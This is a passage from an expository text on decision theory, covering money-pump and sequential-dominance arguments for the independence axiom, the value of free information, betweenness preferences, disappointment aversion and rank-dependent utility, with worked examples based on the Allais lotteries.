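At the second choice, the agent would take the million, as in the earlier Allais tree. It foresees this, so it expects to end up with C if it doesn't pay. Paying gets it D less the fee, which it prefers to C, so it pays. But it could have had D for free by refusing both offers. Whether or not the 11% chance comes up, it ends up $10,000 poorer than if it had refused both.

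In effect, the agent pays someone not to make it an offer. The exploiter would gladly make the offer, since he would get a gamble with an average payoff of about $4.5 million for $1 million. An expected-utility maximizer would never pay the fee. If it prefers E to the million, it can refuse the offer when it comes. If it prefers the million, it also prefers C to D, so it welcomes the offer.

The same scheme works, with or without the square root, on any agent that prefers one lottery to another but reverses that preference when both are mixed with a third, as an agent with rank-dependent utility can. The size of the loss depends on V. This agent would pay at most about $14,700, the equivalent of the gap of 0.0147 between D and C. It would pay only once, because it is then committed to E, and the exploiter would need a new gamble to charge it again.

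### The premises of the pump

The argument against this kind of reversal relies on six assumptions:

1. Separability: at the second choice, the agent compares the million with E just as it would if the choice stood alone. A resolute agent refuses the offer and pays nothing, though Gustafsson replies that it then acts against its own preference.
2. Backward induction: the agent predicts its second choice and takes the prediction into account at the first. Gustafsson applies this only at points that the agent could reach without an irrational choice, so he need not assume that it would stay rational after a blunder.
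3. A limited form of continuity: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still prefers that lottery after some small worsening. Otherwise no fee would be small enough. The continuity axiom is different because it concerns small changes in probabilities.
4. Availability of the offers: the tree must be a possible situation, with the same outcomes that the agent's preferences are about. If getting nothing is worse for an agent that has just turned down a sure million, then keeping E does not really give it D.
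5. No paying for what is free: a rational agent that knows the tree does not pay for something that it could keep by walking away.
6. No preferences that force a mistake: if certain preferences would compel an agent to choose irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational.

The algebra also relies on the reduction of compound lotteries. Without it, an agent might prefer D to C when both are one-stage lotteries but not when the same chances arise in two stages.

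The third assumption may not hold for agents that care only about things that come in whole units, such as coins of the smallest denomination. Gustafsson answers that the exploiter could instead charge such an agent a small chance of losing a coin. The agent would still risk losing a coin for a gamble it could have had for free, without any risk to the exploiter.

Under the sixth assumption, it doesn't matter whether anyone ever builds the tree. This is appropriate for an argument about rationality but not for predicting how AI systems will behave.

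*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson, 2020) reduces the assumptions to two and does without the fee. The first is again that rational preferences never force an irrational choice. The second, which applies at every point in the tree, is that an agent should never follow a plan when it prefers what another available plan would bring. Suppose the agent faces only the 11% chance of a choice between the million and E. At the start, the second principle forbids planning to take the million, because the agent prefers D to C. At the second choice, it forbids keeping E, because the agent prefers the million, so the agent breaks the principle whatever it does.

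Gustafsson describes these assumptions as very minimal. They are few, but the principle about plans is demanding because it requires a plan to be best both at the start and when the options are compared afresh later. Defenders of resolute choice deny that the later comparison has any authority, so for them the argument is circular.

### Which versions of independence the arguments support

Hammond's theorem yields the full axiom, but Gustafsson's fee scheme and its two-assumption variant support only the weak version, which forbids reversals. Expected utility requires more than the weak version, and *Money-Pump Arguments* needs additional assumptions to establish the stronger condition. In the table, p and q are the lotteries the agent compares, and both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

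| Version of independence | What it forbids | Additional assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| No reversal | Preferring p to q, but the mixture with q to the mixture with p | None |
| No reversal when the shared part changes | Preferring the mixture with p when the third lottery is r, but the mixture with q when it is s | A weak dominance principle |
| Strict preference carries over | Preferring p to q without preferring the mixture with p | Completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle |
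| Two-way, as in the standard axiom | Any difference between the ranking of p and q and the ranking of the mixtures | The same, and that the agent always dislikes a pure loss |

The second version matters because the Allais choices do not by themselves violate the first. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C may be indifferent between the million and E, or have no view. If so, the exploiter can't count on the agent to give up E. If the agent strictly prefers the million to E, its preference for D over C is a reversal, and if it strictly prefers E to the million, its preference for A over B is a reversal.

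Gustafsson closes this gap with a scheme that uses only the two preferences in the Allais pattern. An exploiter will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent gets C and may pay $10,000 to swap it for D. If it lands tails, the agent gets B and may pay $10,000 to swap it for A. The agent with the square-root V would pay for the swap either way. Before the toss, the exploiter offers to cancel both swaps for $5,000.

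A coin toss between C and B gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. A coin toss between D and A gives the same chances. If the agent declines to cancel the swaps, it will therefore spend $10,000 and end up with the same overall lottery as before. It foresees this and pays the $5,000 instead, although it could have refused every trade. The dominance principle requires only that the agent prefer a lottery to a copy of it in which every outcome is worse, which even strongly risk-averse agents can accept.

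The same scheme works against the common preferences about Ellsberg's urn. After heads, the agent holds a bet on "red or yellow" and will pay to swap it for "black or yellow". After tails, it holds a bet on black and will pay to swap it for red. The agent pays for the swap to avoid an unknown probability, but the coin toss already cancels that out. Before the coin lands, the agent has an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn, with or without the swaps.

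Neither of the first two versions leads to expected utility, even with the other axioms. Gustafsson proves this with an artificial theory that sorts outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling ones. The value of a lottery is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. A sure good outcome is therefore better than a sure neutral one, but mixing each half and half with a cancelling outcome makes both worth zero. Mixing never reverses the preferences of an agent that follows this theory, and those preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity. The agent still isn't an expected-utility maximizer, because mixing can turn its strict preferences into indifference.

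To exclude such agents, Gustafsson turns their indifference between the mixtures into a reversed preference. Suppose an agent prefers p to q but finds the two mixtures equally good. Gustafsson replaces p with a slightly worse version that the agent still prefers to q. By the stronger dominance principle, the mixture with the worsened p is worse than the mixture with the original p, so by transitivity it is also worse than the mixture with q. The agent now prefers the worsened p to q but prefers the mixture with q to the mixture with the worsened p, so the original fee scheme applies. A similar argument gives the two-way version.

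Completeness matters here because an agent might prefer p to q but be unable to compare the mixtures. The simplest pump can still exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences, provided the agent has the particular preferences that the pump uses. But the argument for the standard axiom works only if rational preferences have no gaps. In 2020 Gustafsson thought that money-pump arguments could not establish completeness, but his later *Money-Pump Arguments* offers a pump for it, and the book's cases for transitivity and for the stronger versions of independence depend on that result. Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down would avoid the pump for completeness, again by giving up separability.

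The argument for continuity, the last axiom needed for expected utility, is weaker still. Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. Some agents that violate continuity will pay a fixed sum for a chance of a better outcome, however small the chance. An exploiter can nearly always keep the money, but runs a tiny risk of having to provide the better outcome. Other agents that violate continuity put avoiding the worst outcome first and consider better outcomes only to break ties. They satisfy the other three axioms, and no scheme can inflict a sure loss on them.

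### Who gets pumped

The scheme with the cancelled offer works only against an agent that predicts its own choices. A naive agent would plan to keep E, see no reason to pay the fee, and then take the million. It would still end up with C, which it initially ranked below D minus the fee.

Another scheme takes money from the naive agent directly. Suppose the agent owns C and can pay $10,000 to swap it for D. If the 11% chance comes up, it can then pay another $100,000 to swap E for $1 million. The naive agent makes the first swap because it plans to keep E. But when it can make the second swap, it prefers the million even after the fee, so it swaps back. It ends up with $890,000 if the 11% chance comes up and a loss of $10,000 if it doesn't. If it had refused both swaps, it would have had $1 million in the first case and nothing in the second. The sophisticated agent foresees the second swap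 and refuses the first.

| Agent | Pay to cancel a later offer | Pay to swap C for D, and to swap back |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays nothing but ends up with C | Pays twice and ends up with C |
| Sophisticated | Pays $10,000 and gets D | Pays nothing and keeps C |
| Resolute | Pays nothing and gets D | Pays $10,000 and gets D |

The resolute agent's payment is not a loss of this kind, because the agent did not own D in the second scheme and so could not have kept it for free.

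In 2026 a dispute arose over whether the sophisticated agent's payment counts as a money pump. *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated agents are immune because they never adopt a plan they will later abandon. Thornley objected in the comments that, on the usual definition, an agent is pumped if it pays for something it could have kept for free while knowing what decisions lay ahead. A sophisticated agent sometimes does this. The author accepted the correction and added a note that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way resolute choice is not.

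Thornley is right about the definition, but the sophisticated agent's choice at the start is not foolish. It knows that it would otherwise give up E, so the fee buys it a real benefit, much as a lock on the liquor cabinet might for a person who drinks too much. However, only the agent's own later choice prevents it from having the gamble for free. The agent pays because its preferences change once the 89% chance of nothing has passed, and it cannot avoid the fee by planning better as long as it decides afresh at each point.

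### Refusing free information

A sophisticated agent that violates independence can also lose out when nobody is trying to exploit it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximizer never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Suppose the evidence can turn out in several ways x, each with probability P(x), and let EU(a | x) be the expected utility of option a given x. Then

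Σ P(x) · maxₐ EU(a | x) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(x) · EU(a | x).

The left side is the agent's expected utility if it looks first and then picks the best option given what it finds. The right side is its expected utility if it picks one option in advance. Looking first cannot be worse, because the agent could pick that same option whatever it found.

For example, an expected-utility maximizer might assign utilities of 0, 1 and 1.3 to nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Without further information, it chooses E over the million, because E has an expected utility of 1.18. If it can first learn whether E will pay, it takes E if it will and the million if it won't, which raises its expected utility to (10 × 1.3 + 1) / 11, or about 1.27. The theorem assumes that the information has no cost and affects the outcome only through the agent's choice.

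In 1988 the decision theorist Peter Wakker showed that agents that violate independence can prefer to refuse free information. Suppose an agent prefers p to q but prefers αq + (1−α)r to αp + (1−α)r. It has to choose between p and q, and it will get its choice if an event with probability α has occurred and r otherwise. If it first learns whether the event has occurred, it will pick p when it has, so its overall prospect is αp + (1−α)r. If it chooses without learning this, it can pick q and get the mixture it prefers. It therefore turns the information down, and would pay a little to avoid it.

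The agent with the square-root V would pay up to $14,700 to choose between the million and E before it learns whether it has escaped the 89% chance of nothing. Good's reasoning fails for this agent because the V of a plan is not the probability-weighted average of the V of its possible results after the news. After the news, V is 1 for the million, 0.880 for E and −1 for nothing. The weighted average is therefore −0.780 for the plan to take the million and −0.793 for the plan to take E, which makes the million the better plan. But at the start the agent applies V to each whole lottery, which gives −0.833 for the million and −0.819 for E, so it prefers the plan to take E.

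This problem is harder to dismiss than the money pump. People can reasonably doubt that anyone will ever offer them the exploiter's trades, but chances to learn something before choosing are common. A sophisticated agent of this kind might skip a test, or rush a decision to make it before the results arrive. Like the money pump, though, the problem depends on separability. A resolute agent can learn the results and still take E, so the information does it no harm. A naive agent accepts the information because it wrongly expects to keep to its plan.

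The sophisticated agent would still accept some information. Suppose it could learn both whether it had escaped the 89% chance of nothing and whether E would pay. It would then take E whenever E was going to pay and the million otherwise. This gives it a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of $1 million, with a V of −0.803, which is better than the −0.819 it gets by choosing E in advance. So it would refuse the first piece of news on its own but choose to receive both together.

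## Betweenness and quasiconvex preferences as weaker replacements

A resolute agent can violate independence without paying the exploiter's fee or turning down free information, because it does not accept separability. In the 1980s several economists looked for a middle position. They kept as much of separability as they thought an agent with unusual attitudes to risk could accept, and worked out how much of independence follows. They arrived at a weaker axiom called betweenness, which concerns only mixtures of two lotteries with each other and leaves out the third lottery that leads to the violation of independence in the Allais choices. An agent that satisfies betweenness can pick A and D, and its V still has a definite form.

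### Mixtures of two lotteries

Betweenness requires that a mixture of two lotteries rank between them or, if the two are equally good, that it be as good as either. Independence implies betweenness. If p is better than q, applying independence with q as the third lottery implies that the mixture of p and q is better than q, and applying it with p implies that p is better than the mixture. The converse doesn't hold, because betweenness doesn't require that the ranking of p and q be preserved when both are mixed with some other lottery r.

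Betweenness combines two restrictions that an agent can satisfy separately. An agent with quasiconvex preferences never ranks a mixture above the better of its parts, and one with quasiconcave preferences never ranks a mixture below the worse of them. The difference shows when an agent is indifferent between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays either $5 million or nothing, and a fair coin decides which of the two it gets. The utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are again 0, 1 and 1.3.

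| The agent's V | Chance of $5 million that is as good as a sure million | V of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility − √(chance of nothing) | 94.7% | 0.952 |
| Expected utility | 76.9% | 1.000 |
| Expected utility + 0.3 × √(chance of $5 million) | 59.2% | 1.048 |

The agents in the first and last rows both violate betweenness. The first has the square-root V from earlier sections. Its preferences are quasiconvex, and it would rather have either option outright than toss a coin between them. The last gets extra value from any chance of the top prize, so its preferences are quasiconcave and it strictly prefers the coin toss.

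Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave a reason for wanting each half of the axiom. Quasiconcavity matters in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the proof that one exists lets players randomize among their moves. A player that strictly dislikes mixtures would rather pick one of those moves outright, so the proof fails. Quasiconvexity matters for choices over time, for a reason from Jerry Green discussed below. Even an expected-utility maximizer will seem to have quasiconvex preferences, and so to dislike mixtures, if it must make other decisions before the uncertainty resolves. Someone who doesn't yet know which of two equally good jobs she will get can't decide where to live, so she would rather have either job for certain.

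Betweenness keeps the indifference lines in the probability triangle straight. The argument that they are also parallel requires mixing in a third lottery, which betweenness doesn't cover, so the slope can change from one line to the next. The lines still can't cross inside the triangle, because preferences are transitive and shifting probability to a better outcome is an improvement.

Betweenness is much more restrictive than requiring only a continuous V. For example, the V that peaks at a 60% chance of a million violates betweenness, because it ranks that mixture above both a sure million and nothing.

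### Dekel's theorem

Dekel's axioms for lotteries with finitely many outcomes are close to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

1. Ordering: preferences are complete and transitive, and there is a best and a worst outcome.
2. Solvability: if p is better than q and q better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
3. Monotonicity: if one outcome is better than another, it remains better when both are mixed in the same proportion with the best outcome, or with the worst.
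4. Betweenness.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a function u(x, v), higher for better outcomes x and continuous in v, that represents them in the following way. Scale u so that the best outcome always has utility 1 and the worst always has utility 0. Then V(p) is the one number v that solves

Σ p(x) · u(x, v) = v.

The left side is an ordinary expected utility, except that the utilities depend on v, the value of the lottery as a whole. A lottery that gives the best outcome with probability v, and otherwise the worst, solves the equation at v. So V(p) is the probability of the best outcome that makes the agent indifferent between such a lottery and p.

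The utility of a million dollars can depend on the lottery that contains it because the agent's indifference lines in the triangle can have different slopes. Each v picks out the indifference line through the lottery that gives the best outcome with probability v and otherwise the worst. The function u(·, v) is the utility function of an imaginary expected-utility maximizer whose indifference lines are all parallel to that one. This imaginary agent may rank lotteries elsewhere in the triangle differently from the real agent, but the two agree about which lotteries lie on the original line, and the equation uses only that fact. Another v gives another line, perhaps with a different slope and so a different utility function. If all the slopes are equal, u does not depend on v and the agent maximizes expected utility.

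An agent can find V(p) by trial and error, since a guess v is too low if the left side exceeds it. Often the agent doesn't need the exact value. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) describes a procedure for picking the best of many lotteries over money. It evaluates every lottery with the utility function for the midpoint of the range of possible values, discards the half that cannot contain the best lottery's value, and repeats. With prizes from $0 to $5 million, ten rounds eliminate every lottery worth at least about $5,000 less than the best one. An agent that uses a badly chosen v as a shortcut can make intransitive choices.

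Much of expected utility theory carries over. For example, the agent is risk-averse if every function u(·, v) is concave in money. The theorem doesn't require V to be smooth, and Dekel constructs preferences that satisfy the axioms but can't be represented by any differentiable V. Machina's method of treating V as nearly linear around each lottery doesn't apply to an agent with these preferences.

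The result also holds without known odds. *Mixture-betweenness* (Payró, 2025) proves a version for any compact convex set of options, and *A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences* (2024) gives a short argument at a similar level of generality. When Payró applies the theorem to events without given probabilities, the agent keeps one utility function but its beliefs vary with v. An investor might prefer a safe asset to a risky technology when the stakes are small, but prefer the technology when they are large, because a bigger stake makes success feel more likely. She has no single set of probabilities, though in the model she must use the same beliefs in every comparison that involves a given investment.

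### Weighted utility and disappointment aversion

A separate utility function for every v is far too much to estimate from anyone's choices. Two special cases require estimating less. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) explains how both fit inside the betweenness class and contain expected utility.

Chew Soo Hong's weighted utility, from the early 1980s, gives every outcome a positive weight w(x) as well as a utility:

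V(p) = Σ w(x) u(x) p(x) / Σ w(x) p(x).

An outcome with a large weight counts as if it were more probable than it is. Chew and Epstein point out that the indifference lines are all rays from a single point outside the triangle. If the weights are equal, that point moves to infinity, so the lines become parallel and the formula reduces to expected utility.

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, let the weight depend on the lottery. An outcome is disappointing if its utility is no higher than the value of the lottery itself, and a disappointing outcome counts 1 + β times as much as any other. The value is the v that solves

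v = [Σ over better outcomes of u(x) p(x) + (1 + β) × Σ over disappointing outcomes of u(x) p(x)] / [1 + β × (chance of a disappointing outcome)].

With β = 0 this is expected utility, so the model adds a single parameter. Gul identifies Allais behaviour with positive β.

Let β = 3. In B, C and D, the only disappointing outcome is getting nothing, which has zero utility, so the numerator is the expected utility.

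| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | the million is certain | 1 |
| B | 1.02 / (1 + 3 × 0.01) | 0.990 |
| C | 0.11 / (1 + 3 × 0.89) | 0.030 |
| D | 0.13 / (1 + 3 × 0.90) | 0.035 |

The agent picks A and D. A 1% risk of nothing is enough to make it prefer the sure million to B, while C and D both carry so much risk of disappointment that one more percentage point hardly matters. In the triangle, the agent's indifference lines have a slope of 13.3 at A and about 3.6 at C. The Allais pattern requires a slope above 10 at A and below 10 at C.

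A β of 3 is severe. This agent values a coin toss between $5 million and nothing at a fifth of the way from the worst utility to the best, whereas an expected-utility maximizer would value it at halfway. A smaller β can also produce the Allais pattern. With these utilities, any β above 2 is enough, and if $5 million had a utility of 1.15 instead of 1.3, any β above 0.5 would be enough.

Weighted utility gives the same four scores as Gul's rule if winning nothing has a weight of 4 and each of the two prizes has a weight of 1. The two rules differ when winning $1 million can be a disappointment. For a coin toss between $1 million and $5 million, weighted utility gives 1.15, the plain average of the two prizes' utilities. Gul's agent would be disappointed to get only $1 million, so it values the toss at 1.06. Its indifference lines get steeper up to the line through the sure $1 million and then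 flatten again, whereas the weighted-utility agent's lines keep getting steeper.

Gul's formula is circular because v appears on both sides. *An Explicit Representation for Disappointment Aversion and Other Betweenness Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2020) gives a version without this circularity. The agent has a set of utility functions, and each assigns a lottery a certainty equivalent, the sure sum it ranks as equally good. The agent ranks lotteries by the lowest of these sums if β is positive and by the highest if β is negative. For lottery B in the table, the certainty equivalents correspond to utilities between 0.990 and 1.02, and the agent uses 0.990. It behaves as if it were unsure of its own utility function and responded to that uncertainty with caution.

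The same formula works for any betweenness agent that departs from independence only in favour of certainty. If such an agent finds a lottery at least as good as a sure sum, it still ranks the lottery's side at least as high after both are mixed with the same third lottery. An earlier version of the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2018), proved that no finite list of utility functions is enough for such an agent unless it maximizes expected utility.

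These agents can be hard to tell apart from expected-utility maximizers. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that when a disappointment-averse agent chooses from a set that contains every mixture of its members, the agent's choice is also optimal for some more risk-averse expected-utility maximizer. A single choice of this kind therefore can't reveal a violation of independence, so an observer has to compare choices from different sets.

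### From a sure sum to a sure loss

In *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, Green (1987) studied which agents an outsider can lead, through a series of exchanges they accept, to something plainly worse than what they started with. The outsider knows the agent's preferences. He can split a risk into stages, whose results the agent sees in turn, and between stages he can offer to replace the remaining risk. The agent accepts any replacement at least as good as what it currently holds, so it satisfies separability. It chooses naively because it never looks ahead.

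"Plainly worse" here means stochastically dominated: for some sum of money the agent is less likely to end up with at least that much than it was at the start, and for no sum is it more likely. Green proved three things:

- An agent that satisfies independence is safe, whatever it owns at the start.
- If the agent starts with a sure sum, it is safe from every such starting point exactly when its preferences are quasiconvex.
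- If the agent violates independence in any way, there is some random starting wealth from which an outsider who can observe how the risk turns out will sometimes make money and never lose any.

The agent that likes mixtures can lose money if it starts with a sure sum. Suppose it has $1.04 million, with a utility of 1.04. The outsider offers to exchange this for a coin toss between $1 million and a 59.2% chance of $5 million. The toss has a utility of 1.048, so the agent accepts. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets $1 million. If it lands tails, the agent gets the gamble, which it finds exactly as good as $1 million, so it will trade the gamble for $1,000,001. Either way, it loses about $40,000.

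Quasiconvexity prevents this, because the agent never prefers a two-stage lottery to both of its possible continuations. If the agent accepts such a lottery in place of a sure sum, at least one continuation must be worth at least that sum to the agent. The same is true at every later stage, so the outsider can't arrange for the agent to lose on every path.

The agent with the square-root V is safe in this sense even though it violates betweenness. Green's theorem therefore supports only the half of betweenness that forbids a strict preference for mixtures. Green considered the theorem a strong argument for that half.

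### Tossing the coin again

Gul and Lantto's argument for both halves of betweenness responds to Machina's objection that an agent may reasonably care about risks it has already borne. Someone who has just missed a large prize, for example, may be disappointed and choose differently from someone who never had a chance at it. Gul and Lantto accept this, but they limit how much past risks may affect later choices.

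Betweenness is equivalent to a condition called weak consequentialism, which replaces separability, if the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, it prefers a dominating lottery, and it carries out the plan it ranked highest at the start. The condition applies when the agent reaches a point where one of the lotteries it ranked highest at the start is still available, and every other option was also available at the start. Taking that lottery must then be acceptable. The agent has no cause for disappointment, since the best option is still there, and no cause for elation, since it has gained no new options.

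The proof uses an agent that wants to randomize again after seeing the result of the first draw. When the agent that likes mixtures chooses between $1 million and the 59.2% chance of $5 million, its favourite mixture gives it the million with probability 75% and scores 1.058. Suppose it draws from this mixture and gets the million, but may still exchange it for another draw. Both options were available at the start, and the mixture was its favourite, so weak consequentialism allows it to draw again. But a plan to draw again lowers the overall chance of the million to 75% of 75%, or 56%, and scores only 1.052. The agent therefore can't both treat the second draw as acceptable and keep to its best plan. If it decided afresh each time it got the million, it would pay up to about $58,000 for every new draw.

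An agent that dislikes mixtures has the opposite problem. The one with the square-root V finds $1 million and a 94.7% chance of $5 million equally good. Suppose it can take the million or toss a coin, where tails gives it the gamble and heads lets it choose between the million and the gamble. It could have had either lottery for certain from the start, so under weak consequentialism it may take the million after heads. But the resulting mixture scores 0.952, which is lower than either lottery alone. If it tosses, its best plan is therefore to take the gamble after heads, only because tails would also have led to the gamble.

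Gul and Lantto prove that betweenness is equivalent to two other conditions. Under the first, if "drive if it rains, bike if it's sunny" and "take the bus if it rains, walk if it's sunny" are both optimal ways to get to work, then so is "drive if it rains, walk if it's sunny". This makes planning simpler because the agent can work out what to do in the rain without deciding what it would do in the sun. The second condition is that the agent acts like an expected-utility maximizer in each decision tree, although its utility function may differ from tree to tree.

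For example, the best plan for Gul's agent with β = 3 in the Allais tree is to play and take E, which yields D, a 10% chance of the best prize. The value of the whole tree is thus 0.10 on Dekel's scale, and at that value the million has a utility of 0.787. E, a 10/11 chance of the best prize, scores 0.909, so the agent takes it. If the choice between the million and E stands alone, the value of the tree is 0.930 and so is the million's utility. That is higher than E's 0.909, so the agent takes the million. To carry out its plan, the agent has to remember only the value it assigned to the tree at the start, whereas a resolute agent with an arbitrary V may have to keep track of everything that could have happened on the other branches.

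Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children challenges weak consequentialism. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child, but once the coin has landed she doesn't want to toss again, although she has the same options as before. Gul and Lantto reply in a footnote that such cases depend on fairness and indivisible prizes, which matter less for a theory of rational choice under risk. This gives a reason to set the example aside, but it doesn't show what is irrational about tossing only once. A resolute agent can defend itself as the mother can, by saying that it planned to randomize and has done so.

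Someone who accepts full separability will object that if the past may affect choice when the options have changed, it is unclear why it may not do so when they haven't. Gul and Lantto's answer assumes that the past matters because of disappointment and elation. That is a fair description of an agent like Gul's, but there is less reason to accept the compromise for agents that violate independence for other reasons.

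### Money pumps that still work

Betweenness doesn't protect an agent from exploitation if it already holds a gamble and decides afresh at each point. Gul's agent values E at 0.929 and the million at 1, yet it prefers D to C. Gustafsson's fee scheme exploits this kind of reversal. If the agent owns D and foresees that it would trade E for the million, it will pay up to about $5,200 to have the offer cancelled, compared with $14,700 for the agent with the square-root V. It would pay as much to choose between the million and E before learning whether it had escaped the 89% chance of nothing. A naive version of the agent pays to swap C for D and then pays again to swap E for the million. Gustafsson's coin-toss scheme, which needs only the two Allais preferences, also works once the exploiter lowers the fees.

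This is consistent with Green's result about sure starting points. An exploiter could first sell the agent D for about $35,000, which is what D is worth to the agent, and then charge it a fee to cancel the offer. The agent would end up with D minus the fee, which is plainly worse than D. But that isn't plainly worse than the $35,000 it started with, because it includes a 10% chance of nearly $5 million.

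Green thought that an argument from exploitation could not dismiss quasiconvex preferences unless the agent actually has the particular random starting wealth the argument requires. This limits the argument less than it seems to, because almost every agent holds some unresolved risk. But the exploiter still needs a risk that changes how the agent ranks the later options, and must be able to observe its outcome.

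A resolute agent with betweenness preferences refuses the later trade and pays nothing, but so does a resolute agent with any other V, including one that prefers mixtures. Money pumps therefore give a resolute agent no reason to adopt betweenness, and the case for the axiom has to rest on weak consequentialism or on the simpler planning that betweenness allows.

### Which half of independence people violate

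Betweenness keeps the indifference lines straight, but another condition is needed to make them parallel. *The Two Faces of Independence* (Burghart, Epper and Fehr, 2014) identifies one, called homotheticity, which requires that two equally good lotteries remain equally good when both are mixed in the same proportion with the worst outcome. For preferences that are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic, independence is equivalent to betweenness plus homotheticity. In the triangle, mixing with the worst outcome shrinks an indifference line towards the worst corner without turning it. Betweenness ensures that the shrunken segment is part of a straight indifference line, so every line has the same slope.

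C is the million mixed with an 89% chance of nothing, and D is E mixed with the same chance of nothing. An agent that prefers the million to E but D to C therefore directly violates homotheticity, though it may still satisfy betweenness, as Gul's agent does. Payró relies on this when he attributes the Allais paradox to indifference curves that are not parallel rather than to curves that are not straight.

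The experiment by Burghart and colleagues complicates that diagnosis. Participants repeatedly chose one of nine lotteries that lay along a line in the triangle, with prizes of 0, 20 and 40 Swiss francs in one half of the experiment and 20, 40 and 60 in the other. The analysis covers 110 people whose other choices were orderly. Hardly anyone satisfied either axiom perfectly, and only nine people's choices fitted homotheticity throughout. The researchers therefore counted how many of a person's 14 choices in each half were jointly consistent with an axiom, and compared the count with those of 15,000 simulated participants who chose at random. By this standard, 74 people satisfied homotheticity and 37 satisfied independence. About a third of the sample passed the homotheticity test but failed the independence test, which implies that they violated betweenness. Another third failed both tests,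 and we can't tell from the data whether they satisfied betweenness.

So a substantial group seems to violate betweenness, the half of independence that Dekel, Gul and Lantto wanted to keep. The evidence is indirect, though. Passing a test means doing clearly better than chance, which is much weaker than satisfying an axiom, and the two tests used different random benchmarks. An expected-utility maximizer should nearly always choose a lottery at one end of the line, so people who simply like to pick from the middle would fail the independence test. To avoid distortions from certainty, the design also left out every lottery with a certain outcome or only two possible outcomes. Those lotteries produce the usual Allais reversals, so the experiment probably understates how often people violate homotheticity. Gul and Lantto called the results of earlier direct tests of betweenness inconclusive.

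In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility together, for each subject individually. For the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence were small compared with departures from ordering or from the rule that a dominating lottery is better. Every theory in this section keeps those two conditions, so replacing independence with betweenness would leave most of these subjects' inconsistency unexplained.

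## Rank-dependent utility and the defence of risk-weighted choice

A betweenness agent may value the same prize differently in different lotteries. Rank-dependent utility, the other main replacement for expected utility, keeps a single utility function but gives each prize a weight that depends on both its probability and its rank among the lottery's outcomes. Economists developed the rule in the 1980s, largely to account for choices like those in the Allais paradox. The philosopher Lara Buchak later argued that a person who follows it can be fully rational.

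### Weighting each improvement

The rule is easiest to see if we first write expected utility in the form that *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out. If a lottery's outcomes, ordered from worst to best, have utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, the agent is sure of at least u₁. It also gets the improvement from u₁ to u₂ if it does at least as well as the second-worst outcome, the improvement from u₂ to u₃ if it does at least as well as the third-worst, and so on. Expected utility is therefore u₁ plus the sum of each improvement times the chance of getting it. For lottery B from the Allais choices, this gives 0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 1.02, as before.

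Risk-weighted expected utility passes each of these chances through a function r:

V = u₁ + Σ r(chance of at least uⱼ) × (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁), for j = 2, 3, …

The function r is continuous and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the agent maximizes expected utility. If r is convex, like r(p) = p², an improvement that is only fairly likely gets much less weight than its probability, so the agent is cautious. If r is concave, like the square root of p, the agent seeks risk. Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that an agent can be cautious or risk-seeking in this way even if its utility is linear in money.

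The case r(p) = p² has a simple interpretation. If the chance of reaching some level is p, the chance that two independent draws both reach it is p². So the agent values a lottery at the average utility of the worse of two draws. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.3 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, it scores the Allais lotteries as follows:

| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | the million is certain | 1 |
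| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.3 | 0.983 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10² × 1.3 | 0.0130 |

The agent picks A and D. An extra percentage point of risk lowers a gamble's value to the agent by about two points when winning is nearly certain, but by only about a fifth of a point when the chance of winning is around 10%.

### An axiom for gambles that rank states alike

To see which part of independence the rule keeps, suppose a draw from 100 tickets decides the Allais lotteries.

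| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Savage's sure-thing principle requires the agent to ignore tickets 12–100 in both choices, because A and B pay the same on them, as do C and D. The rank-dependent axiom requires this only if no ticket pays more than another ticket in one of the four gambles but less than it in a different gamble. The Allais gambles don't meet this condition, because ticket 1 pays less than ticket 12 in B but more in C. They would meet it if tickets 12–100 instead paid $5 million in A and B and $6 million in C and D, because no ticket in any gamble would then pay less than ticket 1 or more than tickets 12–100. The agent would then have to prefer A to B exactly when it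 preferred C to D.

Chew and Epstein call this condition rank separability. They consider an agent that has complete, transitive and continuous preferences and always likes to move probability to a better outcome. They prove that such an agent satisfies rank separability exactly when its V is a sum of terms, each of which depends on one outcome and on where that outcome's probability falls in the ranking. This is more general than the formula above, since r could be different for small and large sums of money. Getting a single r and a single u requires another axiom, under which the agent's comparisons of improvements are the same at every rank.

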